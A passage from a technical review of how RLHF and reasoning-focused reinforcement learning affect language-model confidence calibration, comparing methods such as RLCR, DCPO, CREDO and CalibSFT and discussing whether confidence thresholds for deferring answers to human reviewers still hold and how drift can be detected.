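The multiplier of 2.5 comes from an early experiment at Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their largest base models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A version trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly calibrated. Dividing its logits by the same 2.5 on three evaluations largely fixed this.

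This is the best early evidence that one correction can work across tasks. But Kadavath and colleagues called it a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. They checked the correction with calibration curves, which don't show whether RLHF changed the ranking of answers.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report includes a similar comparison. On part of the MMLU exam questions, ECE was 0.007 before post-training, which included RLHF, and 0.074 afterwards.

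Many companies hide token probabilities from customers, so researchers looked for other scores. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) first confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. It then tested two other scores on five RLHF models, agreement among ten sampled answers and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the results on TriviaQA. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve is the model's average accuracy as the rule releases more of its answers, starting with the most confident.

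| | ECE: agreement | ECE: stated | Accuracy-coverage area: agreement | Accuracy-coverage area: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement for all five models, but it gave a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve for only two. For Claude 1 and Llama-2, agreement was clearly more useful for deciding what to defer, despite its higher ECE. The area also depends on overall accuracy, and the two methods can produce different answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well each score ranks answers.

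Stated confidence was much too high on harder questions. ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.234 on school science questions and 0.389 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Asking the model for four possible answers with a probability for each reduced these errors to 0.065 and 0.203. An operator who adopts this prompt also needs a new threshold.

### Studies that found less harm

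Zhu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also applied RLHF to their instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B model. They trained it for three epochs and tested it on predicting ordinary text, recalling facts and answering MMLU questions. ECE did not rise significantly on any of the three tasks, and further epochs made no difference.

The study's design limits how far this result generalizes to RLHF as a whole. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, and they had found in earlier tests that LoRA limits damage to calibration. GPT-4, rather than human judges, ranked the answers for the preference data. Instruction tuning had already raised the model's ECE, so they found that RLHF added little to existing damage. An operator who chose a threshold for the original model would still have ended up with a miscalibrated model.

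Whether a study finds harm can also depend on how it measures confidence and calibration. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They computed confidence in three ways: adding up the logits of an option's tokens, taking the smallest of those logits, and reading the logit of the option's letter. They measured calibration with ECE, which uses only the probability of the option the model picks, and with static calibration error (SCE), which uses the probabilities of all the options.

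When measured with ECE, calibration improved for some model-task pairs, such as Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. With SCE and the smallest logit, it improved slightly for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two tasks. With SCE and the option's letter, it got worse for every model on every task. Oh and Hwang consider this combination the strictest test and conclude from it that alignment training consistently harms calibration.

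The strictest test is not necessarily the most relevant one for a deferral rule, which uses only the confidence in the chosen option. Errors in the probabilities of the other options don't affect which answers it releases, so the cases in which ECE improved are real exceptions. But like the LoRA comparisons in the previous section, they don't show whether an old threshold still worked. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because it is between base models and finished assistants, which have usually had supervised fine-tuning as well.

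In Oh and Hwang's results, OLMo-7B had the largest relative rise in SCE on every task and Qwen2-72B the smallest, and the order of the models in between hardly changed. They attribute this ordering mainly to differences in the developers' training data and algorithms. If they are right, operators can infer little about one company's RLHF from a result about another's.

### Why reward models favour high stated confidence

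RLHF can raise the confidence a model states in words without changing its token probabilities in the same way. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the effect to the reward model. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The pairs rarely include stated confidence, so the reward model has little chance to learn that "Confidence: 9" is good after a right answer and bad after a wrong one.

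Leng and colleagues tested how reward models respond to stated confidence, using pairs from RewardBench, a test set with a better and a worse answer to each prompt. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer had a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without the confidence scores.

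A language model trained with such a reward model can get a higher score by always stating high confidence. On a set of common-sense questions, the models' stated confidence varied widely before RLHF and was concentrated near the top of the scale afterwards.

Leng and colleagues say that standard RLHF made calibration worse, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table compares Llama3-8B before and after RLHF when it answered without written reasoning. It also gives the average stated confidence implied by the accuracy and ECE, assuming the model was overconfident throughout.

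| | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (SciQ) | 87.3% → 91.1% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 96.6% → 97.9% | 0.607 → 0.651 |
| Common sense | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% → 93.7% | 0.589 → 0.582 |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 91.1% → 91.2% | 0.518 → 0.494 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 87.3% → 89.0% | 0.551 → 0.544 |
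| Counting objects | 48.3% → 49.1% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 98.8% → 99.9% | 0.521 → 0.499 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 12.2% → 11.0% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 98.3% → 99.4% | 0.518 → 0.502 |

Implied confidence rose on all six tasks, as expected from the reward model's bias. But ECE fell on four of them, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. So a threshold on stated confidence might let more answers through after RLHF without a higher error rate among them.

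More seriously, the AUROC column shows that on four of the six tasks, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones before RLHF, and no better afterwards. On the maths problems, the model was wrong about nine times in ten and almost always stated near-complete confidence. The threshold was already nearly useless on these tasks, so RLHF hardly made it worse.

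Leng and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive. In one of their methods, the reward model scores the answer without its confidence statement, which gives $\hat r$. The method compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores and adjusts the reward according to the stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer that scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 if the answer scores one point below. On the common-sense questions, this adjustment reduced ECE from 0.173 under standard RLHF to 0.046, but AUROC changed only from 0.582 to 0.584. The model's confidence came much closer to its accuracy on average, but still did little to help decide which answers to defer.

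### Why agreement can stop matching accuracy

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the contrast between base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. They measure confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers, counting answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as the same.

Base models learn by minimizing cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Take a group of questions with two possible answers, on which a model gives its favourite answer with probability $q=0.7$. If the favourite is right on only 60% of these questions, the average loss is

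$$L(q)=-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The loss is 0.696 at $q=0.7$ and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at $q=0.6$. The model can therefore reduce its loss by lowering its confidence to match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its probabilities based on its confidence would reduce the loss.

Reinforcement learning gives a different incentive. If a right answer earns one point, whether from a reward model or an automatic correctness check, the expected reward on the same questions is

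$$R(q)=0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The model earns most by always giving its favourite answer. All 50 samples then agree, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time. A penalty for drifting from the original model stops training short of this extreme, but does not make $q=0.6$ the best choice.

Cross-entropy training can produce calibration only if the model can make the necessary adjustment. To lower the chance of a "Paris" answer, the model must change the probabilities for its first word, before it has written anything. It therefore needs an internal estimate of how its answers will divide between the possible meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model usually has such an estimate for a simple factual question. It often lacks one for a maths problem that it solves by chain of thought, writing out its reasoning before the answer, because it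 can't predict where the reasoning will lead. This part of the theory relies on proofs of weaker claims and on the assumption that pretraining leaves no easy improvements undone.

The study tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths datasets and two sets of factual questions, and the models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or by chain of thought. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many of the instruction-tuned models were not, and these were typically overconfident.

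The gap was very large for the Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct, which is mostly competition-level maths problems. The table uses a smoothed version of ECE.

| | Base, one sentence | Instruction-tuned, one sentence | Base, chain of thought | Instruction-tuned, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.230 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.203 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.024 | 0.504 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

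If the instruction-tuned models were overconfident throughout when answering in one sentence, agreement among their samples was about 50 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and a threshold chosen for the base model would have been far too permissive. Other models changed much less. For Mistral-7B v0.3, the error on the same dataset was at most 0.211 for both versions and all answer styles.

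The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models went through several kinds of training, so their results do not isolate the effect of preference training. A closer test compared three 7-billion-parameter models, which were the base Mistral model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This supports the theory, although the comparison covers only one family of models and uses DPO instead of standard RLHF.

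The theory predicts calibration only on data like the training data, so it does not guarantee that supervised fine-tuning keeps a model calibrated, even though fine-tuning also uses cross-entropy. A model trained for several epochs on a small set of example answers can match those examples closely and still be overconfident on other questions. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised ECE.

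Chain of thought also harmed the calibration of base models on maths, but by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, yet many of the 50 samples reached a different answer, so agreement was well below accuracy. A threshold on agreement would have deferred many correct answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether this happens because models cannot predict their own answers. They trained small LoRA adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's likely final answers to GSM8K problems without first generating the reasoning. The original models tended to have higher calibration error when these predictions were worse. The test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, but it supports the proposed mechanism more directly than the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models does.

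Instruction-tuned models using chain of thought were mostly underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. Answers scored at 0.7 therefore tended to be correct more than 70% of the time on GSM8K, which has easier maths problems, and less than 70% of the time on OpenMathInstruct. A single temperature worked in the Anthropic experiment, but it cannot correct these models on both datasets, because it would have to make their scores more extreme on GSM8K and less extreme on OpenMathInstruct.

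### Stated confidence in models from 2025 and 2026

Small instruction-tuned models still state high confidence almost regardless of whether they are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Raising the threshold cannot help much if nearly every answer has the same score.

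The activations of such models may still contain better information than their stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a probe can recover a well-calibrated estimate of a model's accuracy from its activations. The direction that encodes this estimate is almost perpendicular to the one that encodes stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). An operator with access to the activations could therefore base the deferral rule on a probe even if stated confidence is uninformative.

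Larger commercial models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The last column below, calculated from each model's accuracy, gives the Brier score it would have had by stating that accuracy every time.

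| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
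| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

For the top four models, stated confidence was clearly more informative than giving the same probability every time. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Opus improved on its constant baseline by about twice as much as Gemini did. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 did no better than a constant, and Flash-Lite did much worse. Most of Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found little relationship between its confidence and its accuracy.

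These results may overstate how well the models would work with a deferral rule. A quarter of the questions were unknowable by design, and the prompt defined 25 as a random guess. A model could improve its score by recognizing these questions and answering 25, an opportunity that rarely arises with support tickets. The test also included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the variation comes from RLHF. All three companies have since released newer models.

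The comparison does show that an upgrade can move stated confidence in either direction. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so its average stated confidence was below its accuracy of 76.0%. Opus 4.5 had almost the same accuracy, but if it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 89%. In that case, an operator who kept a threshold of 0.9 when moving to Opus 4.6 would probably have sent many more correct answers to reviewers. Flash-Lite came out later than the Gemini 2.5 models but was more overconfident than either in the test. An operator who switched to it to save money could have released many more wrong answers at the same threshold.

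## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning change the answer?

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it doesn't favour high confidence, as an RLHF reward model can, but it can't correct overconfidence either.

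Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and has a 40% chance of solving a maths problem. Its expected reward is 0.4 whether it states a confidence of 10%, 40% or 100%. Answering "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the expected reward for guessing is always at least as high as for expressing doubt.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

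$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

Say an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 0.95, it earns 0.9975 when right and −0.9025 when wrong, for an average of 0.4275. If it states 0.70, it earns 0.91 or −0.49, which averages 0.49. Stating 0.50 gives 0.45. More generally, for an answer that is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $q=p$.

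At that point the model's expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone doesn't encourage this, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model that way, its accuracy fell to zero. A logarithmic penalty can also favor wrong answers. With this penalty, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an average reward of about −0.31 even if the model states 0.30, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a reward of 0. In a small guessing game, a model trained with that penalty stopped making real guesses.

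### On the training task and elsewhere

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

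They compared RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with several ways of adding a confidence score to the RLVR model afterwards. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the RLVR model's answers to predict which were right. The probe takes the RLVR model's final-layer activations as input.

| Confidence score | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
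|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

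RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37. If the model was overconfident throughout, ECE fell only because accuracy rose by 23 points, while average stated confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. On the other datasets, confidence rose just as much but accuracy barely moved, so ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Ranking answers by stated confidence also separated correct from wrong answers no better than chance. A deferral rule with a threshold of 0.9 would have released nearly everything, including the 46% of answers that were wrong on the other datasets.

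The RLVR model never stated a confidence during training, and the researchers asked for one only at test time. Its answer-token probabilities were almost as badly calibrated as its stated confidence, but they ranked HotpotQA answers better than any other score in the table. An operator with access to those probabilities could therefore have set a new threshold on them, while no threshold on stated confidence would have helped.

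The harm from RLVR also depends on the model. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on the other datasets was 0.48 both before and after RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.29 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.62.

### Trained confidence on a new population

RLCR had the best calibration on the six other datasets, but its ECE there was still seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. The separate classifier's ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24. Both had learned how often answers with certain features were right on HotpotQA, and that relationship changed on the other datasets. A threshold's meaning can therefore change after transfer even with the best available score.

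RLCR's AUROC hardly changed on the new dataset (0.69 to 0.68), so most of its loss was in calibration, which a few labels from that dataset might repair. The classifier became worse at ranking answers as well, with its AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.58.

The contrast was sharper when Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems. On maths, the classifier ranked answers better than RLCR (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), and both had an ECE of 0.10. On five datasets from other subjects, the classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.55 and its ECE rose to 0.33, while RLCR's figures were 0.60 and 0.25. An operator who compared the two only on maths would have picked the classifier, which did worse on the other subjects.

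Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR transfers better. The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, its confidence has to keep up with its changing accuracy during training, and the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. They tested the first reason and found that without the written analysis, RLCR's ECE on the other datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward accounts for most of the difference.

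RLCR does not always calibrate a model well, even on its training task. With Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.17 elsewhere. This result is an exception to the usual pattern.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with RLCR and tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets, without supporting paragraphs. The RLCR models had lower average ECE than the original models, but also lower average AUROC (0.70 against 0.79 for Qwen). This comparison changes both the training and the confidence measure, because they measured the original models' confidence by agreement in meaning among 16 samples and RLCR's by its stated number. RLVR, which they also measured by agreement, changed average AUROC by at most 0.02 and average ECE by at most 0.014. RLVR may therefore damage stated confidence much more than it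 damages agreement.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the accuracy and calibration parts of a combined reward like RLCR's work against each other. Suppose a model attempts one problem ten times. It is right four times, with a stated confidence of 0.95, and wrong six times, with a stated confidence of 0.85. Its average confidence is 0.89 and its accuracy is 40%. Training for accuracy makes the right attempts more common, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower average confidence, and one way to do that is to make the right attempts rarer, because their confidence is higher. Ma and colleagues prove that the two gradients conflict whenever the model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

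The proof computes the calibration gradient with accuracy held fixed. In the example, if five attempts are right instead of four, average confidence rises to 0.90 but accuracy rises to 50%, so the gap shrinks from 0.49 to 0.40. RLCR also compares the confidence of each attempt with that attempt's outcome. In the example, the penalty is 0.0025 for a right attempt and 0.7225 for a wrong one, so both parts of the reward favour right attempts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RLCR must sacrifice accuracy.

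Experiments give mixed results on whether RLCR reduces accuracy, but any loss is a few percentage points at most. Over five sets of maths problems, Ma and colleagues measured 56.5% accuracy for RLCR. Ordinary RLVR reached 57.4% when they asked for a stated confidence and 60.4% when they used token probabilities. Damani and colleagues found a loss of about one point on HotpotQA and almost none on maths.

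To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). The reward for correctness updates only the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward updates only the stated confidence. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem. On the five maths sets, DCPO lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139, and reached an accuracy of 60.8%. Ma and colleagues tested each model only in the domain it was trained on, either maths or code.

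DCPO penalizes the absolute distance between stated confidence and target, which doesn't quite reward accurate confidence. Suppose the model solves a problem in 70% of attempts and its stated confidence can't separate right attempts from wrong ones. If the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A stated confidence of 0.70 then gets an average penalty of 0.21, while 0.85 gets only 0.15. The reward therefore pushes confidence too high on problems the model usually solves and too low on those it usually fails. An average squared penalty would be lowest at 0.70.

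### Reading confidence without sampling it

Both RLCR and DCPO have the model write its confidence as a number, and in practice it uses only a few numbers. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, instead read confidence from the model's output distribution. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the score is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of the two:

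$$c=\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high})+P(\text{low})}.$$

Because $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can use a squared penalty to move it directly towards a target like DCPO's. A written number is randomly sampled, so training can only reward or penalize the number the model happened to write. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was surprising given the score, such as confident mistakes.

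The finer scale gives an operator more thresholds to choose from when setting a deferral rule. On code, CREDO's scores allowed 932 thresholds, while DCPO's allowed only 10. Half of all answers shared DCPO's highest score, so an operator could not have used a threshold on that score to have the model handle only the most certain 20% of cases.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either maths or code with each method, using three random seeds, and tested every model on both subjects. The table shows average ECE.

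| Training method | Trained on maths: maths | Code | Trained on code: code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.199 | 0.315 | 0.182 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.228 | 0.075 | 0.170 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.330 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 0.103 | 0.138 | 0.064 | 0.117 |

ECE rose in all eight transfers. CREDO had the lowest ECE in every column, but its ECE still nearly doubled from code to maths. Ranking, measured by AUROC, was more stable. After training on maths, RLCR's AUROC fell from 0.831 on maths to 0.792 on code. After training on code, RLCR's AUROC was 0.815 on both code and maths, and CREDO's was 0.850 on code and 0.855 on maths.

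The averages also hide large differences within a subject. The RLCR model trained on maths solved 86% of HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, with an ECE of 0.054. On the harder DeepCoder problems, it solved 39% and its ECE was 0.311.

DCPO produced worse calibration here than in its developers' own tests. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, Ma and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.130, while Fan and colleagues found 0.388. Both groups trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of maths problems, and Fan and colleagues' model was more accurate (47.8% against 28.3%). The training method alone evidently doesn't determine a model's calibration.

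### Starting from a wider range of confidence

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the narrow range of stated confidence to how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so a model that almost never states 0.40 gets little feedback on that value.

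They prove that the pressure to change a model's chance of stating a given confidence value is proportional to that chance. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 40% of the time and states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.40. If it states 0.40 in only 1% of attempts, the push towards 0.40 is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each value half the time.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each training problem, the researchers sample 50 answers and score each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then replace the confidence stated in each answer with the average of that score and the model's success rate on the problem. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right answers get 0.65 and its wrong ones 0.15. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The model learns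 to state confidence from all the selected examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight maths benchmarks and eight general ones, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension.

| | Maths: ECE | AUROC | General: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
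| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

RLVR again lowered ECE on its training subject and raised it elsewhere. CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking on both the maths and the general benchmarks for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. But even with CalibSFT, RLCR's ECE was twice as high on the general benchmarks as on maths.

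A correction fitted on one benchmark would not have fixed RLCR's confidence scores on all the others, because its errors ran in different directions. RLCR was underconfident on MATH-500, a fairly easy set of maths problems. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 points. CalibSFT lowered the ECE on NQ-Open from 0.524 to 0.309, but the remaining error would still make most thresholds unreliable there.

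### Average calibration and frozen thresholds

None of the four groups behind these methods tested a fixed threshold in a new setting or applied a threshold chosen before reinforcement learning to the trained model. Damani et al. and Ma et al. reported calibration and ranking without choosing a threshold. Fan et al. measured accuracy at set levels of coverage, using the test answers to find the thresholds. Wang et al. certified thresholds, but used labelled questions from the same benchmarks they tested on.

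ECE can't stand in for such tests, because it limits the error rate above a threshold only loosely. If the threshold falls on the boundary between two of the groups used to compute ECE, and $\bar p_\tau$ is the average confidence of the released answers, then

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\tau)\le 1-\bar p_\tau+\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau)}.$$

The last term covers the worst case, in which all of the calibration error lies among the released answers. Suppose a rule releases 30% of answers with an average confidence of 0.95. With an ECE of 0.03, like RLCR's on HotpotQA, at most 15% of the released answers are wrong. With an ECE of 0.21, like RLCR's average on the other datasets, the limit is 75%. The real error rate could be far lower, but ECE alone can't rule out that the threshold fails completely.

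Wang and colleagues chose new certified thresholds using half of the questions and tested them on the other half. They measured coverage, the share of questions a model could answer without deferring while meeting an error target. On maths, with a 10% target, RLCR's coverage was 31.4%, rising to 62.6% after CalibSFT. A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would have given 82.0%. On the general benchmarks, even with labels from those benchmarks and a relaxed target of 20%, none of the five reinforcement learning methods had a usable threshold without CalibSFT, so their coverage was zero. With CalibSFT, coverage was between 16.8% and 22.8%, compared with 54.5% for perfect ranking.

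## Can an operator tell that a threshold has failed?

Operators rarely know the selective risk of a deployed rule, because nobody marks the answers the model releases. The cheapest substitutes are numbers the software already records, but paying people to mark some of the released answers gives the most direct evidence.

### Deferral rate and confidence scores

An operator can easily monitor the deferral rate and the histogram of confidence scores. These can show that a new model version gives higher scores or that the mix of cases has changed, but not that answers with the same scores have become less accurate.

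When the software company moved a setting to another menu, for example, its figures might have changed like this:

| Per 1,000 tickets | Replies | Wrong before the change | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.95 or more | 350 | 10 | 35 |
| Score from 0.90 to 0.95 | 250 | 20 | 25 |
| Score below 0.90 (deferred) | 400 | – | – |
| Selective risk | | 5% | 10% |

The error rate has doubled, but the deferral rate is still 40% and the histogram is identical.

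A change in the deferral rate doesn't prove that a threshold has failed. If the scores are still calibrated, a higher rate may just mean that harder cases have arrived and the rule is correctly deferring them. If a company always defers the lowest-scoring 40% of tickets to fit its review budget, the rate can't change, so the company would have to watch the cut-off score instead.

### Detectors for changed inputs

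Saeed and colleagues, who froze thresholds and tested them in new settings, also tested ways to detect a change of setting automatically. For each changed environment, they simulated 50 streams, each with 200 familiar cases followed by 200 cases from that environment.

Two of the detectors used CUSUM, a method that adds up how far each new case departs from normal and raises an alarm when the running total passes a limit. One tracked the probability the model gave its top option, and the other tracked how far its internal representation of each input was from those of the most similar familiar inputs. A third detector counted how often the model chose each label. The table shows the share of streams in which each detector raised an alarm, for Qwen3-0.6B and then Qwen3-4B.

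| Detector | New subject | Half of requests fit no listed purpose | Changed label frequencies | Changed options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 98%, 97% | 98%, 94% | 0%, 0% | 34%, 8% | 2%, 5% |
| Distance from familiar inputs | 97%, 98% | 98%, 98% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 6%, 5% |
| Counts of predicted labels | 97%, 94% | 94%, 98% | 95%, 99% | 70%, 64% | 6%, 10% |

The distance detector flagged new subjects after only 11 or 12 cases on average. It missed the changes when the researchers reordered or reworded the options, because it measured only the input text, which stayed the same.

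Detecting a new kind of input is much easier than telling whether the model will get it wrong. Saeed and colleagues used distance alone to rank individual answers by their risk of error, and the AUROC was about chance, at 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. The larger model, for example, did far better on the users' requests than on the bank queries, though both were unfamiliar. Adding distance to the learned risk score made the deferral rule worse. Over three error targets, violations rose from 16 to 20 in 81 tests for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one.

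*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also criticises detectors that look only for a change in the data, because they raise false alarms when the change does no harm. Its own method, D3M, tracks disagreement between models instead. It provably detects a loss of accuracy, but only under certain assumptions about how the data change. Some assumption is unavoidable, because Afrin and Shihab proved that unlabelled cases alone cannot guarantee calibration. In the support example, several models that had all learned the old menu would still agree with one another.

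### Counting the model's answers

The third detector in the table uses a chi-squared test, which compares the number of times the model chose each label ($O_k$) with the number expected from past data ($E_k$):

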